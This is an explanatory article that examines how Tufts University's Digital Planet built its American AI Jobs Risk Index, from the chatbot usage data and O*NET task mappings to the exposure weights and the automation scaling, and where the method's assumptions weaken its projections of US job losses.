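# The American AI Jobs Risk Index from Tufts University's Digital Planet

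## What the index is and the data behind it

The American AI Jobs Risk Index projects how many US jobs artificial intelligence (AI) could eliminate, and where. Digital Planet, a research centre at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs, released it on 24 March 2026. According to the Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, the index ranks 784 occupations, 530 metropolitan and non-metropolitan areas, the 50 states and 20 industry sectors by the share of jobs that AI puts at risk. It also estimates the wages that would be lost with those jobs.

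Digital Planet published the findings in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026). The title refers to the Rust Belt, the manufacturing region of the Midwest and Northeast that lost much of its industry in the late twentieth century. "Wired Belts" is Digital Planet's name for technology hubs and university towns, which it expects to lose the largest share of their jobs to AI.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, Christina Filipovic and Abidemi Adisa conducted the study. Chakravorti is the Fletcher School's dean of global business and chairs Digital Planet. Three graduate students (Max Agigian, Turan Tashkin and Utsav Subramani) worked on the analysis under their guidance, and four others contributed research. Two American philanthropic organisations, the Heising-Simons Foundation and Omidyar Network, funded the study.

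### The headline figures

The American AI Jobs Risk Index covers 151 million jobs. In its median scenario, AI puts 9.3 million of them, or about 6%, at risk within two to five years. The total ranges from 2.7 million with slower AI adoption to 19.5 million with faster adoption. The annual income at risk is $757 billion in the median scenario, with a range of $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. That is about 7.5% of total pay, which Digital Planet puts at roughly $10 trillion, with a range of 2% to 15%.

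The $757 billion income figure covers only the pay attached to the projected lost jobs. The index calculates it by multiplying each occupation's lost jobs by its median wage. The report's summary describes it as the income that highly vulnerable occupations "account for", which sounds like the whole payroll of those occupations. Dividing the figure by the number of projected lost jobs gives about $81,000 per lost job, compared with roughly $66,000 for the average job in the analysis, so the jobs at risk are, on the whole, better paid than the rest.

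The "median" figure comes from the middle one of the adoption paths that the authors chose, not from a probability distribution of outcomes. The top of the range around it is seven times the bottom, and this spread reflects different assumptions about adoption rather than a statistical margin of error. The total counts only job losses and leaves out any jobs that AI might create. The two-to-five-year horizon is the authors' judgement, since nothing in the calculation converts its steps into calendar time.

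Chakravorti and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings as scenarios, "a structured view of plausible futures, not a forecast". They warn that disruption may come slowly at first and then sharply, because firms have to replace old systems and retrain staff before they can change their workforces. Chakravorti went further in the Fletcher School's announcement, saying that the question was no longer whether AI would displace significant numbers of workers, but where and how fast. The model can't support that claim, because the spread of automation is one of its assumptions. It estimates how many jobs each occupation and place would lose if automation advanced that far and employment responded as it did in the past.

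The authors promised to update the index regularly as evidence came in, but no new edition seems to have appeared by December 2026. Digital Planet's June dispatch still gave the March figures of 9.3 million jobs and $757 billion, and its August dispatch repeated them in summarising an article by Chakravorti. In October, the Comptroller of Maryland's public dashboard, the *Maryland AI Economic Impact Tracker* (2026), used the index to project job losses in the state. The comptroller's staff called the index one of the most comprehensive analyses available, and chose it partly because others can combine its open data with their own. On 23 November, Digital Planet's listing on AI's economic impact showed no revised index, and its newest item was the Maryland tracker.

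The projections start from records of chatbot use that Anthropic and Microsoft published in 2025, and from job counts for May 2024. At the end of 2026, that starting point is more than a year old, which matters more than it would for most labour statistics because AI changes quickly. Digital Planet said that a pickup in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out many-step work on their own, is the kind of change that would push losses towards the upper scenario.

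### Exposure and vulnerability

Most earlier research on AI and jobs measured *exposure*, meaning how much AI could affect a job's tasks, whether or not anyone loses work. A highly exposed job may change a good deal, but its exposure score doesn't show whether the worker will end up faster, busier, doing different work or unemployed. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), a study of how well American workers could cope with losing their jobs, likewise treats exposure as a sign of potential changes to tasks, only some of which will lead to job loss.

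The next step is to project the percentage of an occupation's jobs that will be lost to AI, which the index calls *vulnerability*. A vulnerability of 55% for computer programmers means that the occupation shrinks by 55% in the median scenario. The figure doesn't identify which programmers would be affected. Digital Planet describes firms producing more with their existing staff and so hiring fewer people, often at entry level first. An occupation could therefore lose many of its jobs through retirements and unfilled vacancies, with few or no layoffs.

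Manning and Aguirre use the term differently, for workers who are both exposed to AI and badly placed to find other work. By their measure, 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million people, mostly in clerical and administrative work, have high exposure and low capacity to adapt. The Tufts figure doesn't account for capacity to adapt, so a programmer who finds a new job within a month and a clerk who never works again each count as one lost job.

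The report also defines vulnerability more broadly than it measures it. It defines vulnerability as the likelihood that exposure leads to "actual job loss or significant restructuring", taking into account how industries, firms and workers respond. The calculation covers only job loss, and it reflects those responses indirectly, through the usage records and a formula fitted to past employment. The report lists several other forces that will shape who loses work, including union bargaining power, managers' decisions and licensing rules, such as those that protect radiologists however well software reads scans. None of these has its own term in the model. That simplification is defensible, because managers' decisions would be hard to quantify for 784 occupations, but it makes the vulnerability measure a less complete account of the labour market than the definition suggests.

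### Automation and augmentation

A related distinction is between *automation*, in which AI carries out a task for a person, and *augmentation*, in which AI helps a person who stays involved in the task. Someone who asks a chatbot for a product description and pastes the answer into a catalogue has automated the writing. It would be augmentation if they drafted the description themselves and asked the chatbot which sentences were unclear.

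Digital Planet argues that the more AI helps a person do a job, the more expendable that person can become, whereas much public argument treats this kind of help, called augmentation, as the safe use of AI. Its evidence is a strong statistical relationship: occupations with the most augmented tasks also tend to have the highest projected job loss. Writers, editors, programmers and mathematicians are high on both.

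The economic reasoning is plausible, since a team that works twice as fast may need fewer people. But the correlation between augmentation and projected job loss is weaker support for it than it seems, because both measures draw on Anthropic's records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. An occupation whose tasks people often bring to Claude will tend to score high on both augmentation and automation. The job losses are also model projections that nobody has yet observed, so the correlation can't show that augmented workers go on to lose their jobs.

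### The government datasets

The index links chatbot conversations to jobs by matching what people ask chatbots to do with detailed descriptions of what people do at work. These descriptions come from O*NET, a US government-sponsored database that describes each occupation by its tasks, abilities and working conditions. For each occupation, O*NET lists short task statements, with survey data on how often workers perform each task and how relevant it is to their job. It also rates how physical the work is and assigns each occupation a Job Zone, a grade for how much preparation the job requires. The index uses all of these data at some stage.

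Task statements belong to particular occupations, which makes them awkward to compare. O*NET gets around this with a hierarchy:

- A *task* is something that people in one occupation do, such as writing headlines and captions.
- Each task falls under one or more *Detailed Work Activities* (DWAs), which can apply to several occupations. There are about two thousand of them.
- Each DWA falls under exactly one *Intermediate Work Activity* (IWA), a broader category that groups similar tasks across occupations.

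The index measures AI use at the level of the intermediate work activity (IWA). Anthropic published its Claude data by task, but Microsoft published the data for its Copilot chatbot by IWA, so the index combines them at the coarser level. As a result, very different tasks can be grouped together. Digital Planet's methodology for *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* gives the example of an IWA for providing information or assistance to the public, which covers both the headline-writing that O*NET lists under proofreaders and a bailiff announcing that the judge is coming in. Both tasks receive the same score, even though chatbots write a great many headlines and never do the bailiff's task. Digital Planet knows about this problem and tries to correct it with a later discount for physical work.

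The index uses two editions of O*NET because Anthropic's data follow the task list in version 20.1, from October 2015. It uses that version for the Claude records and version 30.0, from August 2025, for everything else. Intermediate Work Activities (IWAs) connect the two.

O*NET describes jobs but doesn't count them, so the index takes its counts from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, run by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. The survey collects figures from employers on how many people work in each occupation and what they earn, broken down by area and by industry. The index uses the May 2024 edition to convert a projected percentage into a number of jobs in a given area or industry, such as Boston or banking, and then into dollars. Because the survey goes to employers, it leaves out the self-employed, and so misses many people in occupations where freelancing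 is common, such as writers and authors.

The National Employment Matrix, also from the Bureau, is a table of employment by occupation and industry. It provides the list of occupations for which the authors project job losses. O*NET often divides work more finely than the matrix does, so the authors use the Bureau's crosswalk, a table that assigns each O*NET occupation to one occupation in the matrix. When several O*NET occupations match the same matrix occupation, it includes the tasks of all of them. The index excludes fishing and hunting workers because the matrix has no employment data for them.

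The authors also use employment to estimate how much of each activity goes on in the whole economy. They multiply how often a typical worker performs a task by the number of people in the occupation. They need this estimate to judge whether chatbot use for an activity is high or merely reflects how common the activity is. The short method in the report cites the matrix as the source of these employment numbers, while Digital Planet's full methodology cites the OEWS survey.

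The index takes its historical evidence from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who related changes in the tasks of American occupations over several decades to changes in employment. It uses their result rather than estimating a new one. The employment tables in the methodology's list of sources are recent, so the Fletcher School's announcement that the index draws "on 15 years of labor market data" may mislead readers about where the historical evidence comes from.

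### The calculation in outline

Digital Planet starts with usage records from Claude and Copilot, which show how much people use AI for each work activity. It scales these into an estimate of how much of each task AI already does, then projects each task's future automation along an S-shaped curve. Subtracting the automated part leaves each occupation with less work and a different mix of tasks. Autor and Thompson's formula converts those two changes into a percentage of jobs lost. Digital Planet then lowers the percentages for physical occupations and multiplies the adjusted percentages by employment and median wages.

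The exposure score combines three earlier studies of what AI can do. It is not used to calculate the job-loss figures, including the overall figure of 9.3 million. The report's wording tends to obscure this, since it describes vulnerability as exposure that "translates" into job loss, as if the job-loss figures were calculated from the exposure scores. Web and digital interface designers, for example, have the highest exposure score, 100, and a projected job loss of 55%, but the 55% comes from different data and a different method.

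## How the index scores exposure to AI

Alongside its job-loss figures, Digital Planet publishes an exposure score for 757 occupations and for states and metropolitan areas. The score is a weighted average of three older measures of what AI can do, and it is not used to calculate the job-loss figures.

### The three older measures

In 2018, research on AI and work mostly concerned machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by learning from examples. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) used 23 statements to judge how well machine learning suits a piece of work. One statement concerned whether people could measure the actions and results well enough for a machine to learn the connection between them. Raters on a crowdsourcing website scored O*NET's 2,069 Detailed Work Activities against the statements on a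 five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings to score each occupation.

The resulting scores vary little between jobs, from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.11. Task scores within a single job vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would fully automate few jobs, if any, and that employers would instead have to regroup tasks into new jobs. They considered only technical feasibility, not cost or law, and warned that the statements would need updating as the technology improved.

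*A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) starts from abilities instead of tasks. It links advances in AI between 2010 and 2015 to 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and static strength. O*NET rates how much each occupation depends on each ability.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, made the method forward-looking. They chose ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and strategy games, and surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about how closely each application relates to each ability. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten results. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted toward those that matter most in the job. Surgeons and slaughterhouse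 workers both need steady hands, but surgeons also depend on reasoning, so they rank at the 52nd percentile and slaughterhouse workers at the 2nd.

It is unclear which version of the measure the index uses. Digital Planet cites the 2018 paper in its report but lists the 2021 paper in its methodology. It describes the measure as one of past advances in AI, which fits the 2018 version better.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, designed their measure for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Their test was whether an LLM could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 sorted tasks and work activities into three groups:

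- *No exposure*: an LLM would not halve the time.
- *Direct exposure*: a chatbot alone would halve it.
- *Exposure with added software*: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of an LLM could. This group includes tasks that need a system able to handle images.

The share of a job that counts as exposed depends heavily on how tasks in the third group are counted. The strictest version of the measure, α (alpha), counts none of them as exposed, β (beta) counts each as half exposed, and ζ (zeta) counts each as fully exposed. By the human ratings, the average occupation is 14% exposed under α, 30% under β and 46% under ζ. The human and GPT-4 ratings matched 66% of the time under β and 82% under ζ, and Eloundou and colleagues treat neither set as the truth. Their annotators knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often judged work they had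 never done.

### How Digital Planet combines them

Digital Planet sets the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising several measures in one. Imagine a three-dimensional chart in which each point is an occupation and its position shows its three scores. The method finds the straight line along which the points are most spread out, which statisticians call the first principal component. Three numbers give the direction of that line, one for each measure, and Digital Planet uses them as weights:

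Exposure = (0.751 × Eloundou score + 0.590 × Brynjolfsson score + 0.296 × Felten score) ÷ 1.637

The divisor is the sum of the three weights, so the result is a weighted average. The Eloundou score gets 46% of the total weight, the Brynjolfsson score 36% and the Felten score 18%.

Many occupations lack at least one score. The Eloundou measure covers 91% of occupations, the Brynjolfsson measure 70% and the Felten measure 67%. When a score is missing, Digital Planet divides the weighted sum of the remaining scores by the sum of their weights. For example, an occupation without a Brynjolfsson score has a divisor of 1.047, which raises the Eloundou share to 72%. If an occupation has only one score, that score is the result. This method keeps more occupations in the ranking, but occupations ranked next to each other may have scores that measure different things.

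Digital Planet says that the method "objectively identifies the most significant patterns in the data" and avoids arbitrary assumptions. It also says that the weights reflect its own belief that the Eloundou measure offers the best insight, followed by the Brynjolfsson measure. The calculation is objective in the sense that anyone who repeats it on the same numbers will get the same weights. But it gives more weight to measures that vary a lot or move together, which doesn't show that they are accurate, since measures can move together because they share the same flaws.

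The weights also depend on how the researchers scale the scores beforehand. The Brynjolfsson scores run from about 2.8 to 3.9, the 2021 Felten scores centre on zero and the Eloundou scores lie between 0 and 1. Digital Planet must have put them on a common scale, because its results lie between 0 and 1, but it doesn't explain how in its methodology. Stretching the Brynjolfsson scores to run from 0 to 1, for example, would turn small differences in crowd ratings into large differences in exposure.

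The low weight on the Felten score is also puzzling. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, found a correlation of 0.83 between LLM exposure and the 2021 Felten score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the three measures had equal spread when they were combined, a correlation that high should have given the Felten score a much larger weight than 0.296. Either the spreads were unequal or Digital Planet used the 2018 version, which Eloundou and colleagues found mostly unrelated to their scores after accounting for other measures.

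The Eloundou measure is the only one of the three that rates LLMs directly, which is a good reason to give it the most weight, and a better one than the statistics.

Digital Planet scores a place by averaging the exposure scores of the people who work there. Its published example is Abilene, Texas, which has 50 chief executives with a score of 0.63 each. They contribute 50 × 0.63 = 31.5 to the city's total. All occupations together contribute 31,890.5, and dividing by the 63,940 workers in the calculation gives an average of 0.50. Both the total and the worker count exclude people in occupations with no score. The average is useful mainly for comparing Abilene with other cities. It does not mean that AI could do half the work there or replace half the workers.

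### The exposure ranking

Digital Planet publishes the occupational scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Computing jobs score highest and manual jobs score lowest.

| Most exposed | Score | Least exposed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 100 | Roof bolters, mining | 0 |
| Web developers | 98.3 | Excavating and loading machine operators, surface mining | 0 |
| Database architects | 98 | Orderlies | 4.2 |
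| Computer programmers | 97.1 | Coating, painting and spraying machine operators | 5 |
| Data scientists | 96.9 | Fiberglass laminators | 6.3 |

Some of the highest scores probably rest on the Eloundou measure alone. Four occupations, including project management specialists and fundraising managers, tie at exactly 87.5. Shares of tasks, such as seven out of eight, easily produce ties like this, but a blend of three differently scaled measures rarely would. Several occupations near the top, including data scientists and web and digital interface designers, were also added to the federal occupation list only in 2018, so studies that used the older list would have no score for them.

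Digital Planet averages the human and GPT-4 ratings from the Eloundou measure but doesn't specify whether it used the α, β or ζ version. It most likely used ζ, the most generous, unless it stretched the final scores to fill the scale. Under β, the highest human rating for any occupation is 84.4, so the average of the two ratings could not exceed 92.2, but twelve occupations in the ranking score higher. Under ζ, a score of 100 would mean that the raters thought suitable software could halve the time for every task a web designer does, though the designer might still have to do the remaining work.

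A job that scores 0 may still be at risk from other technology. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) compared exposure measures across 332 occupations and found that jobs highly exposed to robots tend to have low exposure to language models.

### How much the ranking depends on the method

The older measures disagree sharply about some jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave animal scientists the second-lowest score of any occupation, but the human raters in the study by Eloundou and colleagues put them among the five most exposed. Averaging such scores gives a middling number that neither study supports.

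Newer measures agree with the Eloundou scores much more closely, but mostly because they also separate desk work from manual work, an easy distinction. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three language models to rate how far AI could learn each O*NET task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The resulting occupation scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the β version, but this fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 after the researchers removed tasks that AI could not physically do. The weaker agreement on the remaining tasks may partly reflect a real difference between work that AI can learn and work that it can speed up.

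Which language model does the rating seems to matter less, at least for some uses. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compared exposure scores from a panel of models with a survey of 5,762 workers. The link between exposure and reported use of AI was positive and statistically significant for every model.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026) is the most detailed test of these choices. The researchers had seven openly available language models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. They kept the test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but updated the assumed technology to a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They also gave the models news and research passages about AI, and facts about working conditions. They published one version of the index based only on the ratings and another fitted to records of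 Claude use.

Their main finding concerns the tasks that need added software. The 2023 GPT-4 ratings put 41% of tasks in this group, but the new models put only 12% to 24% there. The credit that these tasks receive changes the number of American workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5:

| Credit for tasks that need added software | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | New index, ratings alone | New index, fitted to Claude use |
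|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right amount of credit depends on what the index is for, so no data can settle it. That is true of a measure of today's exposure, but the choice matters less as companies build the software. Six of the seven new models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, as one would expect if chatbots can now do some of the work without that software. The comparison can't prove this, because the models, the instructions and the assumed technology all changed at once.

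The full-credit row matters most for the exposure map because it corresponds to ζ, the version Digital Planet appears to use. On the 2023 ratings, moving from half to full credit doubles the number of workers above the threshold, with no change in what AI can do.

The order of occupations changes less than the count. The rank correlation between the 2023 ratings and the index fitted to Claude use is 0.92 with half or full credit, but 0.54 with no credit. Fitting the index to Claude use also raises the average exposure of the best-paid fifth of workers relative to the worst-paid fifth, from 3.9 times as high on the ratings alone to 4.9 times.

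Even with half credit, some occupations' scores change a lot. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. Digital Planet ranks court reporters seventh, with a score of 96.4. The lower figure may not be the right one, because Mouchel and colleagues used fairly small models to judge what much larger systems can do and had no outside check by people who know the jobs. But a gap that wide makes any single occupation's place in the exposure ranking much less certain than a score to one decimal place suggests.

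## How chatbot records become automation scores

Digital Planet uses the Claude and Copilot records to infer how much of each task AI already does, because nobody measures this directly. It compares how often people use the chatbots for an activity with how often American workers carry out that activity.

### The Claude records

The Claude data come from Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They sampled one million conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. About 208,000 of these came from the United States. The sample dates from 4–11 August 2025, according to file names in the dataset that Anthropic (2025) released.

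Claude itself labels the conversations, using a method that Handa, Tamkin and colleagues introduced in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). It matches each conversation to an O*NET task by working down from broad groups of tasks to specific ones. It also sorts conversations into five types by how the person worked with Claude. Two types count as automation:

- *Directive*: the person hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further discussion.
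- *Feedback loop*: the person hands over a task and then sends corrections, such as asking for a more casual version of an email.

The other three count as augmentation. In *learning*, the person asks for an explanation; in *task iteration*, the person and Claude work together; and in *validation*, the person asks Claude to check finished work. Automation made up 49% of conversations in August 2025. When Appel and colleagues repeated the labelling with an older Claude model, the figure was 45%, so the share depends partly on which model does the labelling.

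For each task, Digital Planet multiplies the number of US conversations by the proportion that count as automation. A task with 1,000 US conversations, 60% of them automated, would score 600. Digital Planet then adds up the task scores in each Intermediate Work Activity (IWA), dividing a task's score evenly among its detailed activities if it has more than one. Tasks that don't appear in Anthropic's data score zero, whether AI can't do them or people use other software for them.

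The index uses conversation counts from the United States but automation proportions from worldwide data. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with heavy Claude use, such as the United States, tend to delegate less to it, even when the mix of tasks is similar. The worldwide proportions therefore probably overstate American automation. This matters little if the overstatement is similar for every task, because a later step removes any error that affects all tasks equally.

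The Claude score also doesn't account for whether Claude did the work well. When Anthropic later included success rates, its assessment of which jobs were most exposed changed.

### The Copilot records

The Copilot conversations are older, dating from January to September 2024. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) drew them from US users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free consumer chatbot. The main sample held about 100,000 conversations. A second sample of the same size held conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, but Digital Planet doesn't use those ratings.

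OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every conversation twice, once for what the user wanted and once for what Copilot did. If someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user's activity is resolving computer problems, while Copilot's is advising others on technology. If someone asks for a spellcheck, both activities are editing. An average conversation matched about three intermediate work activities (IWAs) on the user's side and six on Copilot's.

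These labels are uncertain. Tomlinson and colleagues had three of their researchers label 195 conversations by hand, then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was about 0.51 among the researchers and about 0.40 between the researchers and GPT-4o. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to blurred boundaries between activities, which often leave no clear right answer.

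Digital Planet takes three numbers for each IWA, separately for the user's side and the chatbot's side:

- *Activity share* is the IWA's share of all recorded activity. A conversation that matches four IWAs adds a quarter to each.
- *Completion rate* is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the task, as judged by a language model.
- *Scope* reflects how much of the activity Copilot could handle. Digital Planet describes it as an average rating, but Tomlinson and colleagues define it as the share of conversations rated "moderate" or higher.

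The Copilot score for an intermediate work activity (IWA) is the smaller of two products, one for the user's side and one for the chatbot's. Each product is share times completion rate times scope. In an invented example, the user's side has a share of 2%, a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50%, which gives 0.8%. The chatbot's side has 3%, 70% and 30%, which gives 0.63%, so the IWA's Copilot score is 0.63%.

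Microsoft doesn't divide conversations into automation and augmentation, so Digital Planet uses this rule to do so. It reasons that when AI automates a task, the user and the AI both complete the same activity. That makes sense for a single conversation, but Digital Planet compares totals across all conversations. For example, a shop assistant might ask Copilot how to advise a customer, which counts advising others on products as the user's activity. A shopper might ask Copilot which kettle to buy, which counts it as the chatbot's activity. Advising others on products would then get a positive score even if the user's activity and the chatbot's never matched in any one conversation. In 40% of the conversations, the user's activities and the chatbot's had nothing in common.

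### From usage to present automation

Digital Planet divides each source's scores by their total, so that each set adds up to 1, then adds the two scores for each IWA. This gives Claude and Copilot equal weight, although the Copilot conversations are about a year older and were with a much weaker generation of models.

Digital Planet then divides the combined score by the IWA's share of all work in the economy. To estimate that share, it converts O*NET's survey answers on task frequency into yearly counts, from 1 for "yearly or less" to 2,080 for "hourly or more". It adjusts these counts for workers who never do the task, then multiplies by employment. The share is based on how many times people do a task, not how long it takes, so a two-minute phone call counts as much as a report that takes all afternoon.

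Finally, Digital Planet scales the ratios so that the highest one equals 25%, its assumption about how far AI has already automated the most affected tasks. The following example uses invented numbers and averages the two shares instead of adding them, which gives the same result after scaling.

| Invented activity | Claude share | Copilot share | Average | Share of US work | Ratio | Present automation |
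|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6% | 8% | 0.2% | 40 | 25% |
| B | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 4 | 2.5% |
| C | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.06% |

Every task in activity B starts with an automation score of 2.5%.

The chatbot records determine only how activities score relative to one another, while the overall level of the scores comes from the 25% assumption. The scores would therefore stay the same if everyone used chatbots twice as much for the same mix of activities.

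The highest ratio also affects every other activity's score. If A's ratio were 80 instead of 40, B's score would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%, even if people used AI for B just as much as before. The highest ratio could easily belong to a rare activity, where a few mislabelled conversations can change the ratio a lot. This is hard to check because Digital Planet's methodology doesn't name the activity.

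Tomlinson and colleagues use their own data more cautiously than Digital Planet does. In their measure of how relevant AI is to each occupation, an activity counts once it passes 0.05% of recorded use, and further use adds nothing. They chose this approach partly because the users of one consumer chatbot may not be typical. Digital Planet uses the actual shares of recorded use, so the habits of Claude and Copilot users directly affect its scores.

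### Whether frequent use means replacement

Comparing chatbot use with the amount of work makes sense only if chatbot users are doing the work that O*NET counts, and often they aren't.

Editing is the clearest example. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a nearly identical labelling method to 105,000 conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Microsoft's office software. Editing written material made up 22% of user activity, far more than its share of work in the industries they examined. They attribute this to people in all sorts of jobs editing what they write, while O*NET lists editing as an activity for only a few, such as copy editors. An accountant who asks Copilot to tidy an email therefore adds to the AI use for editing, but not to the amount of editing work that Digital Planet divides by. This raises the ratio and makes editors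 appear more automated.

The problem also affects activities other than editing. Counts and colleagues found that, among the activities that appeared in workplace Copilot conversations, an activity's share of Copilot use had almost no correlation with its share of US work (−0.01 on the user's side and 0.17 on the chatbot's). So an activity can get a high ratio mainly because O*NET records little of it.

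Many chatbot conversations aren't for work. Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026), classed 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as personal and 19% as coursework, which leaves less than half for work. Digital Planet describes no step that removes non-work conversations, so someone planning dinner could add to the automation score for developing recipes and menus, an intermediate work activity (IWA) in O*NET.

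Claude's users also do an unusual amount of programming. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai use in August 2025, but those occupations account for only 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's June report (2026). Appel and colleagues attribute the heavy use partly to Claude's strength at coding and partly to programmers' readiness to try new tools. Programming probably should score high, but how high it scores partly depends on which chatbot supplied the data. The index doesn't include ChatGPT, which people use more for writing.

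Even when workers hand their own tasks to AI, they may not lose their jobs. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against inferring job losses from the activities that AI performs. They give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose.

Appel and colleagues make a similar point about directive use, which grew from 27% of conversations in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. The usage records are consistent with either better models or people learning to delegate well. Better models would put workers who do those tasks at greater risk of displacement, while better delegation could make the most adaptable workers more valuable.

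Evidence from users and employers is also mixed. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their conversations and found that those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This is weak reassurance, because people enthusiastic about AI may be more likely both to delegate and to feel hopeful. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. That fits Digital Planet's view that jobs can disappear without dismissals, although Anthropic's customers don't represent employers in general.

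### Different tasks with the same score

Digital Planet gives writing headlines and announcing a judge as an example of two tasks that are awkwardly grouped together. If the two tasks were equally common, and chatbots did 10% of the headlines and none of the announcements, both tasks would get a score of 5%. That score would overstate how much of the bailiff's task of announcing the judge is automated and understate how much of the proofreader's headline writing is.

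Digital Planet later discounts the scores of physical occupations, which can correct the bailiff's score but not restore the proofreader's. Tomlinson and colleagues handle the problem earlier in the calculation and more precisely, by identifying the physical tasks within each IWA and excluding them when calculating what AI can perform for an occupation.

Some groupings combine tasks that involve different technologies. The intermediate work activity (IWA) "Program computer systems or production equipment" covers both writing software and programming factory machines. People use Claude for a lot of software work, so workers who program factory machines start with a high score for that part of their job, whether or not they use chatbots for it.

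### Business software and agents

The index's Claude data cover only the chatbot website. Companies can also build Claude into their own software through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send work to another. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of API use was automation. API customers also used Claude more for coding and office work, and less for education and writing, than website users did. Digital Planet couldn't include API use because its method starts from US conversation counts and Anthropic published no geographic data for the API.

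The score doesn't count API use, and this omission probably matters most for office and customer service jobs. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic noted that automated support for payment and billing problems was common in API use. A company that answers billing questions this way replaces work its staff once did, which is closer to what the index is meant to measure than a person asking a chatbot for advice.

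Agents create a further problem because the index counts conversations. Anthropic said in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. Across chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. The median session in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, took one prompt. An agent session can last for hours and replace many chats, so counting sessions would still understate how much work agents do.

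Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Few employers are anywhere near that ratio, but it suggests how much work chatbot records could miss as agents spread.

### Usage since the index's data

Augmentation has overtaken automation again on Claude.ai. Automation made up 43% of conversations in the original study by Handa and colleagues, according to Empirical Economics of AI's *Anthropic Economic Index Report*, an online research summary. It reached 49% in August 2025, the month the index uses, and exceeded augmentation for the first time in Anthropic's reports. By November 2025, augmentation was ahead again at 52%, and rose to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap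 is widening*. Digital Planet therefore used Claude data from a month with unusually high automation. That alone would not raise its projections, because scaling removes changes that affect all activities equally.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai but rose by 14% in API use, much of which now comes from Claude Code. Programmers were moving from the chat window to tools that do more of the work on their own, so the decline on Claude.ai doesn't mean people were delegating less overall. Anthropic expects this shift to signal more imminent change in the affected jobs.

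Automation also fell sharply in the API data over the winter, which seems to contradict this. PPC Land attributes the fall to how the workflows are classified. Claude Code breaks a project into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one separately, so the figures may no longer show that someone handed over the whole project.

In a newer Microsoft study, Counts and colleagues tracked use of Microsoft 365 Copilot from June to September 2025. Requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of prompts, while requests to refine existing text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Most use was still assistive, with people bringing tasks and Copilot supplying advice, explanations and other help. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace product and the index uses data from a consumer chatbot, so we can't compare the two sets of figures to learn how Copilot use in general has changed since 2024. But 82%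 to 89% of Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat use is for work, which would make it a better source for a future edition of the index.

Use is also growing fast. In July, Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reported that the number of business customers giving Copilot to most of their information workers had grown by nearly 75% in one quarter. Growth like this would not change the index's scores unless the mix of activities also changed or Digital Planet raised its 25% assumption.

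Replacing the August 2025 Claude.ai records with newer ones could make the programming scores less accurate. As coding moves to agents and business software, it makes up a smaller share of chatbot conversations. An update based only on Claude.ai would therefore tend to show less automation of programming while programmers were delegating more of it.

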